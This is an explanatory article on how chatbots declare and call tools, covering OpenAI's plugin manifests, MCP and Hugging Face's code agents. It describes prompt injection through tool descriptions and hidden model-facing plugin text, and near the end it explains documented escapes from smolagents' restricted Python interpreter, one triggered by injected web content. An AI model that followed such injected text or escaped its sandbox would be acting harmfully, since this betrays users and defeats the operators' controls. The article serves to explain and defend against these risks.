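# Plugins and Tool Use in Chatbots: How Tools Are Declared, What the Systems Share, and the Risks of Tool Access

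## How a chatbot calls a tool

A chatbot is a program that uses a language model, a system trained to produce text, to converse with people. Many chatbots can also use tools to search the web, read a calendar, send an email or order groceries. A tool is a function or service that another program runs at the model's request. It has a name, a description and defined inputs. A plugin is an installable extension that gives a chatbot tools, written instructions or both. Outside companies and individual developers supply many plugins. A user who installs one of these adds a stranger's text to the conversation and relies on the stranger's software to work as described.

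The model itself cannot read or change a calendar or a shopping list. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement that launched plugins for its chatbot, that a language model can only emit text, and that another process has to follow any instructions in that text. That process is the host, the application that runs the model and shows it the tools. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Desktop app are hosts, as is any program whose developer pays for access to a model and adds tools to it. A tool call is a written request in the model's output to run a tool with particular arguments. The host has to recognise the call, run the tool and put the result into the context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output.

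### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a to-do service to a chatbot and types "add milk to my list". The service offers three tools: `get_lists`, `add_todo` and `delete_todo`. The host sends the model the user's message together with a definition of each tool. In the format that OpenAI prescribes in its current guide for developers, OpenAI's *Function calling*, the definition of `add_todo` could look like this:

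```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "add_todo",
  "description": "Adds one item to one of the user's lists.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "list": { "type": "string", "description": "Name of the list" },
      "item": { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the item" }
    },
    "required": ["list", "item"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
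}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The part under "parameters" follows JSON Schema, a standard for specifying which fields a piece of JSON must contain and their types. OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, which gives the model instructions, in a syntax its models have been trained on. A tool definition therefore takes up space in the context like any other text, and OpenAI bills it as input. The company suggests that developers start a turn with fewer than 20 functions, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Its newer models can search a larger collection and load a definition only when a task requires it.

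Before the first call, the model has little information about a tool beyond its definition. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only the schema and, later, the results. OpenAI recommends that developers apply an "intern test" by asking whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model receives. The test helps an honest developer write a clear description, but it doesn't detect a false one. If the code behind `add_todo` also copied every item to an advertiser, the definition above would look the same. A provider can also write a description that steers the model towards something the user never asked for. This is one form of prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an outside source as instructions, against the user's wishes.

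Given the message and the definitions, the model either answers in words or writes one or more tool calls. OpenAI's default leaves this open, but a developer can require a call, force a particular function, restrict the model to some of the tools or switch them all off. For the milk request the call would consist of the name `add_todo`, an identifier for this particular call, and the arguments:

```json
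{ "list": "groceries", "item": "milk" }
```

The user never mentioned a list of groceries. The model supplied the word, perhaps from an earlier message or only because milk is a grocery. The last line of the definition turns on OpenAI's strict mode, which makes the arguments fit the schema. The host can therefore rely on getting two pieces of text under the right names, but this doesn't guarantee that the user meant that list. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in anything their program already has. For example, the host would supply the user's account number itself, so the model could not get it wrong.

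At this point the list has not changed, because the call is still only text. The host reads the call, finds the code for `add_todo` and runs it, typically by sending a request to the to-do company's server with some proof that the user has an account there. Before running the code, the host can check the arguments, ask the user to confirm the call, or refuse it. Most safeguards that depend on the user's approval have to operate at this stage.

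The server replies, for instance with a short piece of JSON containing the new item's number and the status "added". The host labels the reply with the call's identifier and returns it to the model. OpenAI lets developers choose the format, whether JSON, an error code or plain sentences, and the model interprets it. In the basic version of the procedure, the host resends the tool definitions and the user's message along with the model's call and the tool's output. The model then writes that milk is on the groceries list.

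Sometimes the model makes another call before it answers. If the server had returned an error because no groceries list exists, the model could call `get_lists`, find a list named "shopping" and call `add_todo` again with that name. Anthropic describes this as a loop. Each response from the model includes a stop reason. If the reason is tool use, the host runs the tools and sends back their output. Any other reason ends the loop, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. One response can also contain several calls, so a request for milk, eggs and a reminder to phone the dentist might produce three at once.

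The model bases its final message to the user on the text that the tool returned. If the server had replied "added" and then lost the item, the model would have written the same confirmation. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* warns people who trade through the plugin of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that a chat response alone does not confirm that a trade went through, and that they should check their Coinbase account if they are unsure before trying again.

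### The parties to a tool call

The user makes the request, the model writes the call and the host carries it out. The provider is the person or company that supplies the tool or plugin, in this case the to-do company. A third party is anyone whom a call affects without being the user, the provider or the company that operates the host: the flatmate who shares the shopping list, say, or the recipient of an email that a chatbot sends. (Companies often write "third-party plugin" for a plugin from an outside provider, which is a different sense of the words.)

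One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT, operated ChatGPT and, in March 2023, supplied two of the first plugins, a web browser and a Python code interpreter. Expedia, Instacart, Slack and other outside companies made the others. Developers who build applications on a model mostly write their own tools. Anthropic says such custom tools account for the vast majority of tool use on its platform. These developers can write a tool's description, run its code and deal with the consequences themselves.

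With a plugin, those jobs fall to different people. The provider writes the descriptions and receives the arguments. The operator of the host decides which plugins to list and when to ask for confirmation. The user decides what to install, and the flatmate has no part in any of these decisions. The user has less say over each use, since ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant to a request. Someone who installed the to-do plugin in spring and forgot about it may find in autumn that the chatbot has added an item to a list after a remark about milk.

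### Tools that read and tools that change something

Some tools only retrieve information, while others change something. `get_lists` returns the contents of the user's lists without changing them, and a weather tool or a web search also only retrieves information. `add_todo` and `delete_todo` change the list, and the examples in OpenAI's guide include tools that issue refunds and send emails. Anthropic distinguishes actions with side effects from fetching data. Calling a retrieval tool by mistake usually leads to a wrong or irrelevant answer, but a mistaken change remains after the conversation ends, and a sent email is hard to take back.

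OpenAI's first browsing plugin could make only GET requests, the kind a web browser uses to fetch a page, so it could not submit forms or carry out other "transactional" operations. OpenAI claimed only that this limit reduced certain risks. Some risk remained because a GET request sends an address to a server, and that address can contain words from the conversation.

Reading also brings private material into the context. In 2023 OpenAI released a retrieval plugin that searched a person's or an organisation's own documents. OpenAI judged that the plugin had no external effects and that its main risks were data authorization and privacy. `get_lists` is similar. If one of the user's lists holds questions for a doctor's appointment, fetching it changes nothing but brings the text into the model's context, and the model may copy it into the arguments of the next call to another provider's tool.

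Hosts now build the distinction into their settings. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT users gained a choice of three rules for connected apps: always ask, ask before making changes, or ask only before important changes. Only the third rule requires judging which changes are important. Adding milk to the list is presumably unimportant and deleting the whole list is presumably important, but many calls lie somewhere between.

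### Where the tool runs

OpenAI designed its 2023 plugins to call services on the provider's own servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which hosts discover and call tools on a server, started with local servers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced support for them in Claude Desktop. Willison (2024), in a blog post of the same title, explained that these "servers" were processes that the desktop app itself ran and exchanged messages with, so they ran on the user's machine. Anthropic promised that toolkits for remote servers would follow soon.

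Both arrangements are now common. A ChatGPT plugin can connect to an outside service, or it can include an MCP app that runs on the user's computer. OpenAI notes that saving the plugin to an account does not make the MCP app's tools available on the web or on a phone. A company that supplies a model may also run tools on its own machines, as Anthropic does for web search and code execution. With Anthropic's web search, a single request from a developer's application can lead to several searches before a response comes back.

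Where a tool runs affects who can see the data and who can alter the tool. The provider of a remote to-do service can see the arguments of every call and change what `add_todo` does without the user installing anything. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, a guide for plugin developers, presents both abilities as advantages of running a server, but a dishonest provider could also exploit them. However, the remote service cannot open files on the user's laptop unless another program sends them.

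A local tool can keep a to-do list in a file on the user's laptop without involving a to-do company. But unless the tool runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and functions a program can use, it can reach whatever the computer allows, which may be every document on the disk. A local tool also does not necessarily keep data on the laptop. If the model runs in a company's data centre, as ChatGPT's models do, the host has to send the list there before the model can read it.

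### Dates

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on March 23, 2023. Each plugin had a manifest, a machine-readable file that identified it and stated where to find the description of its tools. In May 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, released Transformers Agent, in which the model generates program code to carry out a task (Hugging Face, *Agents & Tools*); Willison described the release on May 10 in *Hugging Face Transformers Agent* (2023). On November 6, 2023, OpenAI launched GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT whose "actions" built on plugins and could reuse a plugin's manifest (*Introducing GPTs*, 2023). Users could start no new plugin conversations from March 19, 2024, and existing ones were to end on April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's community forum. Anthropic published MCP on November 25, 2024. OpenAI returned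 to the word "plugin" in March 2026, at first only in its programming assistant Codex (OpenAI, *Plugin UI changelog*). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces plugins for its Codex programming assistant* (2026) dates the launch to March 27, about five months after Anthropic released a similar feature for its own assistant, Claude Code. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's App Directory with a Plugin Directory. Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard for packaging MCP servers together with skills (folders of written instructions for a kind of task), appeared on August 6, 2026. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* lists its publishers as Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and says Google joined as a maintainer the same day. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI ended the creation of new GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces. Custom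 actions do not transfer automatically when a GPT is moved to a plugin, so users have to set up a replacement for them (OpenAI, *Configuring actions in GPTs*).

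## OpenAI's 2023 plugin manifest

To offer ChatGPT a to-do list in 2023, a provider had to run a server with an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The provider also had to publish two files about the server. The first file was an OpenAPI specification, which lists a web service's endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) and their inputs and outputs. OpenAPI is a general standard unrelated to OpenAI. The second file was the manifest, `ai-plugin.json`, which identified the plugin and linked to the specification. OpenAI presented the arrangement as an early attempt at an open standard and told developers that they could use an existing API or write a new one for the model.

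### The fields of the manifest

솔웅 (2023), in *Chat GPT Plugin*, copied the example plugins from OpenAI's documentation and added a Korean translation. The simplest is a to-do list without a login. The manifest below follows that example, with the fields in a different order, an invented address and the two descriptions from OpenAI's launch post:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "v1",
  "name_for_model": "todo",
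  "name_for_human": "TODO Manager",
  "description_for_model": "An app for managing a user's TODOs",
  "description_for_human": "Manages your TODOs!",
  "api": {
    "type": "openapi",
    "url": "https://todo.example.com/openapi.yaml",
    "is_user_authenticated": false
  },
  "auth": { "type": "none" },
  "contact_email": "support@todo.example.com",
  "legal_info_url": "https://todo.example.com/legal",
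  "logo_url": "https://todo.example.com/logo.png"
}
```

The first field gave the version of the manifest format. The next two gave the plugin's names. People saw `name_for_human`, which could be a company's full name, while the model used `name_for_model` to identify the plugin. OpenAI limited each name to 50 characters.

A provider had 120 characters to describe a plugin to people and 8,000 to describe it to the model, though OpenAI planned to lower the second limit. The longer description gave the provider room to explain what the plugin did and how the model should use it. Users did not normally see this text. *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the documentation, which said that OpenAI put the plugin's description, endpoints and examples into a message to ChatGPT that was "invisible to end users". The two descriptions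 did not have to match, so a dishonest provider could tell users one thing and the model another.

OpenAI suggested that providers begin the description written for the model with "Plugin for" and then list the plugin's functions. It asked them not to control ChatGPT's mood or exact wording, and not to push the plugin on users who had not asked for that kind of service. One of its examples of what to avoid would have had the model offer a to-do plugin whenever a user mentioned a task or plan. OpenAI did not strictly follow its own advice, since the model description in its sample sports statistics plugin included an instruction always to display results in tables.

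The `api` entry linked to the OpenAPI specification, and `auth` set out how ChatGPT should identify itself or the user to the provider's server. The remaining fields were meant for people to read. OpenAI wanted the email address for support and for safety or moderation problems, and `legal_info_url` linked to a page such as a privacy policy. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) collected the manifests of 268 plugins from OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, then used the links in them to download the API specifications and privacy policies.

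### A fixed place on the provider's domain

The manifest had to be at a fixed path, in this case `https://todo.example.com/.well-known/ai-plugin.json`. ChatGPT looked for it there when someone installed the plugin, and the installation failed if the file was missing. A person therefore had to be able to publish files on a domain to offer a plugin under that domain name.

OpenAI treated the domain that served the manifest, minus any leading "www.", as the plugin's root domain. The OpenAPI file and the server that received the calls both had to be on the root domain or one of its subdomains, so the to-do company could not publish a manifest that made ChatGPT send requests to a bank. If the OpenAPI file named several servers, ChatGPT used the first one that met this requirement, or the file's own domain if none did. A redirect from `foo.example.com` to `bar.foo.example.com` was acceptable, but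 a redirect to `example.com` or to another company's site was not.

These rules covered only the requests that ChatGPT sent. A provider's server could then contact any other service, and some plugins were designed to do this. One called Shopping tools offered searches of AliExpress and eBay from its own address, `shoppingtools.biz`.

All traffic also had to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, with a valid public certificate, except for plugins under development on a programmer's own computer. In *"Couldn't find manifest." error on "Develop your own plugin"*, a developer could not register a plugin because its manifest was available only over unencrypted HTTP. Switching to HTTPS solved the problem.

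After editing the manifest, the developer had to submit it again through the plugin store, but ChatGPT fetched the latest OpenAPI file each time it made a request. A provider could therefore reword the endpoint descriptions, which the model also read, without submitting anything. According to Iqbal and colleagues, OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed. To enforce that for the OpenAPI file, the company would have had to keep checking the live version.

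### The OpenAPI file and a request for milk

The manifest identified the plugin and gave the model a general idea of when to use it. The OpenAPI file described each operation, and a provider could leave endpoints out of it. OpenAI's documentation gave the example of a social media company that lets the model read posts but not comment on them, which would reduce the chance of spam.

This fragment, adapted from OpenAI's example, covers adding an item. It is in YAML, a text format that uses indentation where JSON uses brackets:

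```yaml
servers:
  - url: https://todo.example.com
paths:
  /todos/{username}:
    post:
      operationId: addTodo
      summary: Add one item to the user's list
      parameters:
        - name: username
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: { type: string }
      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              type: object
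              required: [todo]
              properties:
                todo:
                  type: string
                  description: Text of the item
      responses:
        "200":
          description: OK
```

The HTTP method `post` sends data to a server. The operation needs a username, which goes in the address, and the item's text, which goes in the request body. In this example, each username has one list, so the model does not have to choose between lists.

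Suppose a user types "add milk to my list". In the sequence Iqbal and colleagues describe, the model first uses `description_for_model` to decide whether the request calls for the plugin. It then uses the summaries in the OpenAPI file to choose an endpoint and the schema to determine what data to send. Here it also needs a username, which the user has not given. For this case, OpenAI's file contained an instruction to find out the username first if the model did not know it, and "otherwise" to use the name "global". Read literally, this means using "global" when the username is known, which cannot be what OpenAI intended. A model can often infer the intended meaning, but the rule would have had to be corrected for an ordinary program.

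If the user gives the name "alex", ChatGPT sends this request:

```http
POST /todos/alex HTTP/1.1
Host: todo.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"todo": "milk"}
```

The server adds milk to the list and replies with the text "OK" and status 200, the standard code for success. The model bases its confirmation to the user on this reply. If a request failed, the model might try it up to ten times, so a server that added the milk but failed to reply could end up with several entries for milk.

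A developer ran OpenAI's to-do server in May 2023 and published the log in *cURL commands to test TODO plugin server independent of ChatGPT*. ChatGPT fetched the manifest, the OpenAPI file and the logo, and the first POST request came about a minute later. The developer then sent the same kinds of request by hand with cURL, a command-line program, and the server answered them too. The server had no authentication, so it could not distinguish ChatGPT from anyone else who knew the address.

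The developer's tests also revealed two flaws in the example. According to OpenAI's specification, a request for the list would return an object containing a field called "todos", but the server returned a bare list. A model can read either form, but a program that enforced the specification would reject this reply. The second flaw is harder for a model to notice. When the list held only item number 0, the developer asked the server to delete item number 1. The server deleted nothing and replied "OK", because OpenAI's sample code, as 솔웅 copied it, gives that answer whether or not the item exists. A chatbot that saw only this reply would probably have told the user that the item had been deleted.

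### The four authentication values

The `type` under `auth` could have one of four values:

- `none`: ChatGPT sends requests without any credentials.
- `service_http`: ChatGPT attaches a secret key that is the same for all its users. The key shows the provider that the request comes from ChatGPT, but not which person is behind it.
- `user_http`: each user enters a personal key when installing the plugin, and ChatGPT attaches that key to the user's requests.
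- `oauth`: ChatGPT sends the user to the provider's login page and afterwards receives a token for that user's account. The manifest supplies the addresses for these steps and a `scope`, the part of the account that the permission covers.

The `service_http` version of OpenAI's to-do list plugin checked a service key on every request but took the username from the model rather than from the user's own login. If Alex asked ChatGPT for the list of a flatmate, Sam, the key would be correct and the server would return Sam's list. The manifest for this version still had `is_user_authenticated` set to false.

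Setting up a service key confused developers. In the forum thread *Service level authentication*, they asked what the term meant and how to start, and one asked whether every user would have to go through the process. Others explained that the developer does it once, and users never see it. The developer gives ChatGPT the secret key, receives a verification token, and adds the token to the manifest. Anyone can read the manifest, so the token cannot serve as a password, but it can show that the person registering the plugin can edit the file on that domain. One developer in the thread had found no way to replace the secret key without resubmitting the plugin, so an old key might stay in use for a long time.

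With `user_http`, the person installing the plugin pastes in a bearer token, a key that works for whoever holds it, according to *Plugins (deprecated)*, a page from the code repository of OpenAI's retrieval plugin. Few ordinary users are likely to have done this. *OpenAI Chat Plugin 認証についてドキュメントを読んでみた*, a Japanese developer's notes on the authentication page, cites a rule barring plugins with user authentication from the store. But the store listed plugins that used OAuth, such as the image-captioning plugin Pixellow, so either the rule applied only to `user_http` or OpenAI later relaxed it.

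OpenAI's sample manifest entry for OAuth, which a developer posted in *Has anyone got ChatGPT plugin to work with OAuth?*, had an empty `scope` field. Providers could use this field to limit access or leave it blank.

### KAYAK's plugin

The travel search company KAYAK supplied one of the first plugins. Iqbal and colleagues reproduce a simplified version of its files from June 6, 2023. The plugin has the same name, "KAYAK", for users and for the model. The two descriptions also match, apart from a full stop, and say the plugin can search for flights, places to stay and rental cars, or find destinations within a budget. Users who read the description in the store therefore knew what the model received from that part of the manifest.

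The OpenAPI file, rather than the manifest, covers departure airports and dates. It defines an endpoint called `searchFlights` at `/search/flight` on KAYAK's own domain. One input is `origin`, the place where the flight starts. According to a note in the file, KAYAK will approximate the origin if the request omits it. ChatGPT could send a user's country and state with a plugin request, which might have helped KAYAK guess, but a user in northern California who forgot to name an airport could still have received flights from Los Angeles.

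`searchFlights` and `addTodo` both use the POST method, although `searchFlights` only looks up flights and `addTodo` changes the user's list. The method alone therefore does not distinguish tools that read from tools that change something, yet the confirmation rule in OpenAI's documentation relied on the method to make that distinction.

### Fields that a program can check

A program can check the form of every field in the manifest, but the model or a person has to interpret the text.

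| Field | What a program can check | What takes a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| `name_for_human`, `name_for_model` | at most 50 characters | whether the name is misleading |
| `description_for_human` | at most 120 characters | whether it gives users a fair idea of the plugin |
| `description_for_model` | at most 8,000 characters | when to use the plugin, and whether the text is honest |
| `api` | the link works, the file follows the OpenAPI format, and the domain is right | what the endpoint summaries and input descriptions mean |
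| `auth` | the type is one of the four values, with the entries it needs | whether the login protects the right data |
| `contact_email`, `legal_info_url` | the domain matches the plugin's | whether anyone answers, and whether the policy is accurate |

OpenAI did not always carry out the simple checks. It approved a plugin called AI Gift Finder whose contact address had two @ signs. It also approved Drink Maestro, which had a Gmail contact address and linked to a file on GitHub for its legal information. According to OpenAI's documentation, the address and the legal information should both have been on the plugin's own domain, `drinkmaestro.space`.

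Drink Maestro's description for the model gave ChatGPT the persona of a silly bartender who makes puns and uses a lot of emojis, although OpenAI had asked providers not to set the chatbot's personality. A length check would miss this, because the text was well within the 8,000-character limit. The persona is unlikely to harm anyone, but a program that only counts characters would also pass an instruction to do something harmful.

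### The platform's other rules

OpenAI's own testers had found ways to abuse plugins before the launch, and the company placed other restrictions on providers besides the rules on domains and HTTPS. A plugin that acted on a user's behalf had to use authentication. Providers had to follow OpenAI's content policy and could not use another company's image generator. Iqbal and colleagues also report that OpenAI gave providers only temporary user identifiers, which lasted no longer than a day or a single chat session. This made it harder for a provider to link a user's conversations unless the user logged in.

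Users had to install a plugin and then enable it for a session. According to MIT Sloan, they could use up to three at a time. A plugin that OpenAI had not yet reviewed could have at most 15 users.

OpenAI required a confirmation step for changes to a user's data. The forum thread on descriptions quotes the documentation: "for POST requests, we require that developers build a user confirmation flow". Because this wording covers every POST request, KAYAK would have had to ask before every flight search. The rule also made the provider responsible for a check meant to protect the user from the provider's own mistakes or dishonesty. OpenAI's to-do example has no confirmation step, so a plugin copied from it would have lacked one too. Neither the manifest nor the OpenAPI file contains an instruction for the model to confirm anything, and the server adds or deletes an item as soon as the request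 arrives.

Iqbal and colleagues consider the restrictions a step in the right direction but not enough to secure the platform. They also cite anecdotal evidence, including developers' experiences, that OpenAI did not fully enforce the restrictions. The contact details of AI Gift Finder and Drink Maestro are consistent with that evidence.

### From plugins to GPT Actions

Gizmodo reported that OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen on November 6, 2023, the day it launched GPTs. Logan Kilpatrick, the company's head of developer relations, told an unhappy developer that plugins were not going away "yet". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in an interview that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them in that form. OpenAI later asked the publisher to take the interview down.

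The GPT Store opened in January 2024 with hundreds of thousands of GPTs, according to Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*. The plugin store had held little more than 1,000 plugins. OpenAI closed the plugin store to new installations in March 2024, three weeks before the last plugin conversations ended. In a statement quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI said GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins.

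Actions, which let a GPT call outside services, kept the plugin structure of an API with a machine-readable specification. Developers chose the authentication method in the GPT editor instead of the manifest, selecting "None" (the default), "API Key" or "OAuth". *GPT Action authentication*, a copy of OpenAI's guide, suggested that developers consider going without authentication for a user's first interactions, because people might leave if they had to sign in. OpenAI's current documentation, *Plugins*, now uses "plugin" for a package of skills, MCP servers and, optionally, a user interface.

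## Hugging Face's agents, which act by writing code

A tool call in OpenAI's 2023 plugins was a request to one endpoint of one service. In Hugging Face's Transformers Agents, the model instead wrote a short program that called the tools, which were Python functions. The host, which was the developer's own software using Hugging Face's library, then ran the program. A model that acts this way is called a code agent.

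The agents came with version 4.29.0 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running openly available models. Most of their tools were models that generated images, captioned them, translated text or read it aloud. Willison gave the example of asking for a picture of the sea and then asking for an island to be added to it.

### The prompt of 2023

According to Hugging Face's *Custom Tools and Prompts*, the host assembled a four-part prompt. It began with instructions to solve the task with simple Python commands, followed by a list of tools, with each tool's name and description on one line. The third part gave several worked examples, each with a task, a sentence about which tools to use, and a program. The prompt ended with the user's task and the words "I will use the following", so a model trained to continue text would name its tools and write a program in the same pattern.

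The model had no other information about a tool, so the description had to name every input in a sentence. Developers also listed the types of the inputs and outputs (text, image or audio), but only the Python interpreter and an automatic demo page used that list. In Hugging Face's *@huggingface/agents*, a JavaScript version, developers declared a tool together with sample code that used it.

Small differences in wording could change which tool the model picked. When a developer asked StarCoder, an open model for writing code, to "Show me a tree", it chose a tool that marks out objects in an existing picture, though none had been supplied. "Create an image of a tree" worked because those words also appeared in the image generator's description. When asked for an image of a house and a car, the model generated each separately and then tried to transform the car into a house. Hugging Face renamed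 the transforming tool "modifier" and edited its description, after which the model produced two separate pictures. Getting both objects into one picture required rewording the request again. These are single examples with a 2023 model, and a current model would probably handle them all, but they show that whoever names and describes a tool influences how often the model uses it.

Developers could publish their tools on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's site for sharing models and code, and other developers could load them with one line of code. An outside provider's Python code then ran on the machine of the developer who loaded it, whereas a ChatGPT plugin of that year ran on the provider's server. A new tool replaced any existing tool with the same name, and the developer got a message about the change.

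### The to-do list as a Python function

In 2023 a developer declared a tool as a class, a Python structure that held the name, the description and the code to run. Later versions also accept an ordinary function with a marker called a decorator on the line above it. The tool for adding an item could look like this, where `todo_service` stands for the to-do company's own software:

```python
from smolagents import tool

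@tool
def add_todo(list_name: str, item: str) -> str:
    """Adds one item to one of the user's lists.

    Args:
        list_name: Name of the list.
        item: Text of the item.
    """
    todo_service.add(list_name, item)
    return "added"
```

The decorator takes the tool's name from the function, the types from the first line of the function, and the descriptions from the text between the triple quotation marks. The host puts these into the prompt. They contain much the same information as the JSON definition of `add_todo` that a developer would write for OpenAI's models. The last two lines of the function carry out the tool's action.

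Suppose the user asks for milk, eggs and bread, but only if they are not on the groceries list yet. A current code agent might write:

```python
groceries = get_lists()["groceries"]
added = []
for item in ["milk", "eggs", "bread"]:
    if item not in groceries:
        add_todo("groceries", item)
        added.append(item)
final_answer(f"I added: {added}")
```

The loop makes up to three calls, and each depends on what `get_lists` returned. The `final_answer` tool ends the run and gives its argument to the user.

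This program is compact, but it has two weaknesses that a series of structured calls would be less likely to have. It compares exact text, so if the list already contains "Milk", the program adds "milk" again. A model that had read the list itself would probably have avoided the duplicate. The program also ignores the reply from `add_todo`. If the reply was that the list was full, the user would still read that the items were on it, because the model wrote the confirmation before any of the calls ran.

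### From one program to a loop

The first agents wrote one program per request. Hugging Face introduced Transformers Agents 2.0 on May 13, 2024, and the documentation from that period describes both this method and a new one. `CodeAgent` still used the old method, planning every step in advance and then running them all at once. If the user had no list called "groceries", the program above would stop with an error, and the agent could not try again.

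The new `ReactAgent` worked in a loop, and the model wrote a short thought before each action. In the version that wrote code, the result the model read before its next step included anything the program printed. A run could take up to six steps by default. Hugging Face instructed the model not to put too many operations into one block of code and to print intermediate results. A model following this advice would print the user's lists before adding to them. `ReactJsonAgent` followed the same loop but wrote each action as a structured call in JSON.

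Hugging Face then moved the agents into their own library, smolagents. According to piwheels' *smolagents*, which tracks the package's releases, version 1.0.0 came out on December 31, 2024, and the newest listed version, 1.26.0, on May 29, 2026. Transformers dropped the agents in version 4.52, according to Hugging Face's *Tools*.

Hugging Face's *smolagents* kept the name `CodeAgent` after the move but now uses it for an agent that works in a loop. According to the README for version 1.26.0, the library also offers a `ToolCallingAgent` for structured calls. Both can use models from many companies and tools from any MCP server, so a developer can give either agent the same to-do service.

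### Code compared with structured calls

Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for smolagents, gives four reasons for having agents act by writing code. A program can nest one action inside another, or define a sequence of actions once and reuse it. It can store a result, such as a generated image, in a variable. Code can express anything a computer can do. Models' training data also already includes a great deal of good code.

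In its 2024 prompts, Hugging Face wrote out three of the same sample tasks for both its JSON agent and its code agent. One task was to find out whether Guangzhou or Shanghai has more people. The JSON agent searched for each city in a separate step and answered in the third. The code agent ran both searches in one program and answered in the second step. Across all three tasks, the JSON agent needed eight steps and the code agent needed five.

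Part of that difference came from a rule in the JSON prompt, which allowed only one action at a time. For the groceries request, a model limited to single calls would need five responses: one to fetch the lists, three to add the items, and one to answer. Current models, which can write several calls in one response, would need three. The program above needs one, or two if the agent looks at the lists first. Code still has an advantage when later calls depend on earlier results, but the advantage is smaller than it is over one-at-a-time calls.

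Published measurements also favour code, but the evidence is limited. Hugging Face states that code agents use 30% fewer steps than agents that write structured calls, and do better on difficult benchmarks. The README does not list the models or tasks behind this figure. The tutorial cites *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, a 2024 paper, so the evidence is more than two years old and predates the models people use today. Hugging Face also compared several leading models on a mixture of benchmark questions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the closed models. But that test compared code agents with the same models working without an agent, so it cannot show whether code works better than JSON.

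LangChain, which makes another agent framework, has since added a small interpreter in which a program can call tools from an approved list. The company reports that in early testing some tasks used up to 35% fewer tokens, the units in which models read and write text, though this is a best-case figure for its own product. One likely reason for the reduction is that intermediate results stay in the program's variables. If a to-do service returned 400 old items, a program could count the overdue ones and pass only that number to the model, while a model making structured calls would normally have all 400 in its context.

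Code gives the host less control over what the model can ask for. A user can confirm a structured call by answering a simple question such as "Delete item 4 from groceries?" But a program with the same three to-do functions can go through every list and delete whatever matches a condition, so the user would have to read the code to approve it in advance. A developer can instead make `delete_todo` pause and ask, but then a loop over 50 items produces 50 questions. Hugging Face acknowledges that code agents give the model much more freedom on the developer's system, which brings higher risk.

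### The restricted interpreter

Running a program that a model has just written is dangerous if the program can do anything Python can, such as delete files or send data over the network. Hugging Face's early answer was that the program could call only the tools the developer had supplied. This argument holds only if the interpreter really confines the program to those tools and the tools themselves are harmless.

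Hugging Face wrote its own interpreter to confine the program, instead of using the standard one. The smolagents version, `LocalPythonExecutor`, first turns the program into a syntax tree, which represents each operation and its parts. It then carries out the operations one at a time and stops with an error if it reaches one that Hugging Face has not defined.

By the time of smolagents, a program could use the supplied tools and also import modules, Python's packages of ready-made functions, if they were on an approved list. The tutorial says the user has to add each module explicitly, but an error message printed in it lists eleven that the user had not added, for mathematics, dates, random numbers and similar purposes. The module for operating-system commands, `os`, is not among them. Some harmless modules contain links to dangerous ones, as `random` does to `os`, so the interpreter has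 to block those links too.

Other limits stop programs that run too long. The tutorial's example of an endless loop ends after a million iterations. Hugging Face's current reference page, *Python code executors*, gives a default time limit of 30 seconds and a maximum of 50,000 characters of printed output.

Hugging Face has become steadily more cautious about these protections. An early version of its tutorial *Secure code execution* called the interpreter "designed for security" and reported that the company had used it in many cases without seeing any damage. It also said the interpreter was "not watertight". For example, if a developer allowed an image-processing module, a program could fill the hard drive with pictures. The version for release 1.13.0, from April 2025, called isolation from the local machine the only secure way to run a model's code. The README for version 1.26.0 says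 that programs can bypass the interpreter's restrictions and that developers "must not" use it as a security boundary.

The April 2025 tutorial also lists ways harmful code could arise. The model might make a mistake while trying to help, or someone might have tampered with the model itself. A web page might contain a prompt injection. If an agent is open to the public, a stranger can ask it for something harmful.

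### Escapes from the interpreter

Researchers have since found ways to escape the interpreter. NIST's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes how attackers could use modules and functions that the interpreter allowed in version 1.14.0 to run any code on the host machine. Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.17.0, released in May 2025, two months before NIST published the entry. The flaw bears on the early argument because an approved list gives little protection if something on it gives access to everything else.

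A second escape used Python attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, which can give a program access to the language's internal workings. In August 2025 a Hugging Face developer announced that version 1.21.0 blocked such calls, but that the interpreter was still "not fully isolated". OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), a September entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the escape's severity 7.6 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write the harmful code.

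That condition matters because Hugging Face had written in April that its own examples of targeted attacks would require a compromised model, which it considered unlikely with well-known models. This escape does not require one. A web page containing the right instructions might be enough, if the agent read and followed them.

NIST's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, from March 2026, reports that the fix for the second escape was incomplete in a development version of release 1.25.0. A method of attack was already public, and the maintainers had not responded to an early warning. The flaw was rated medium severity, at 5.3, on a newer version of the rating scale.

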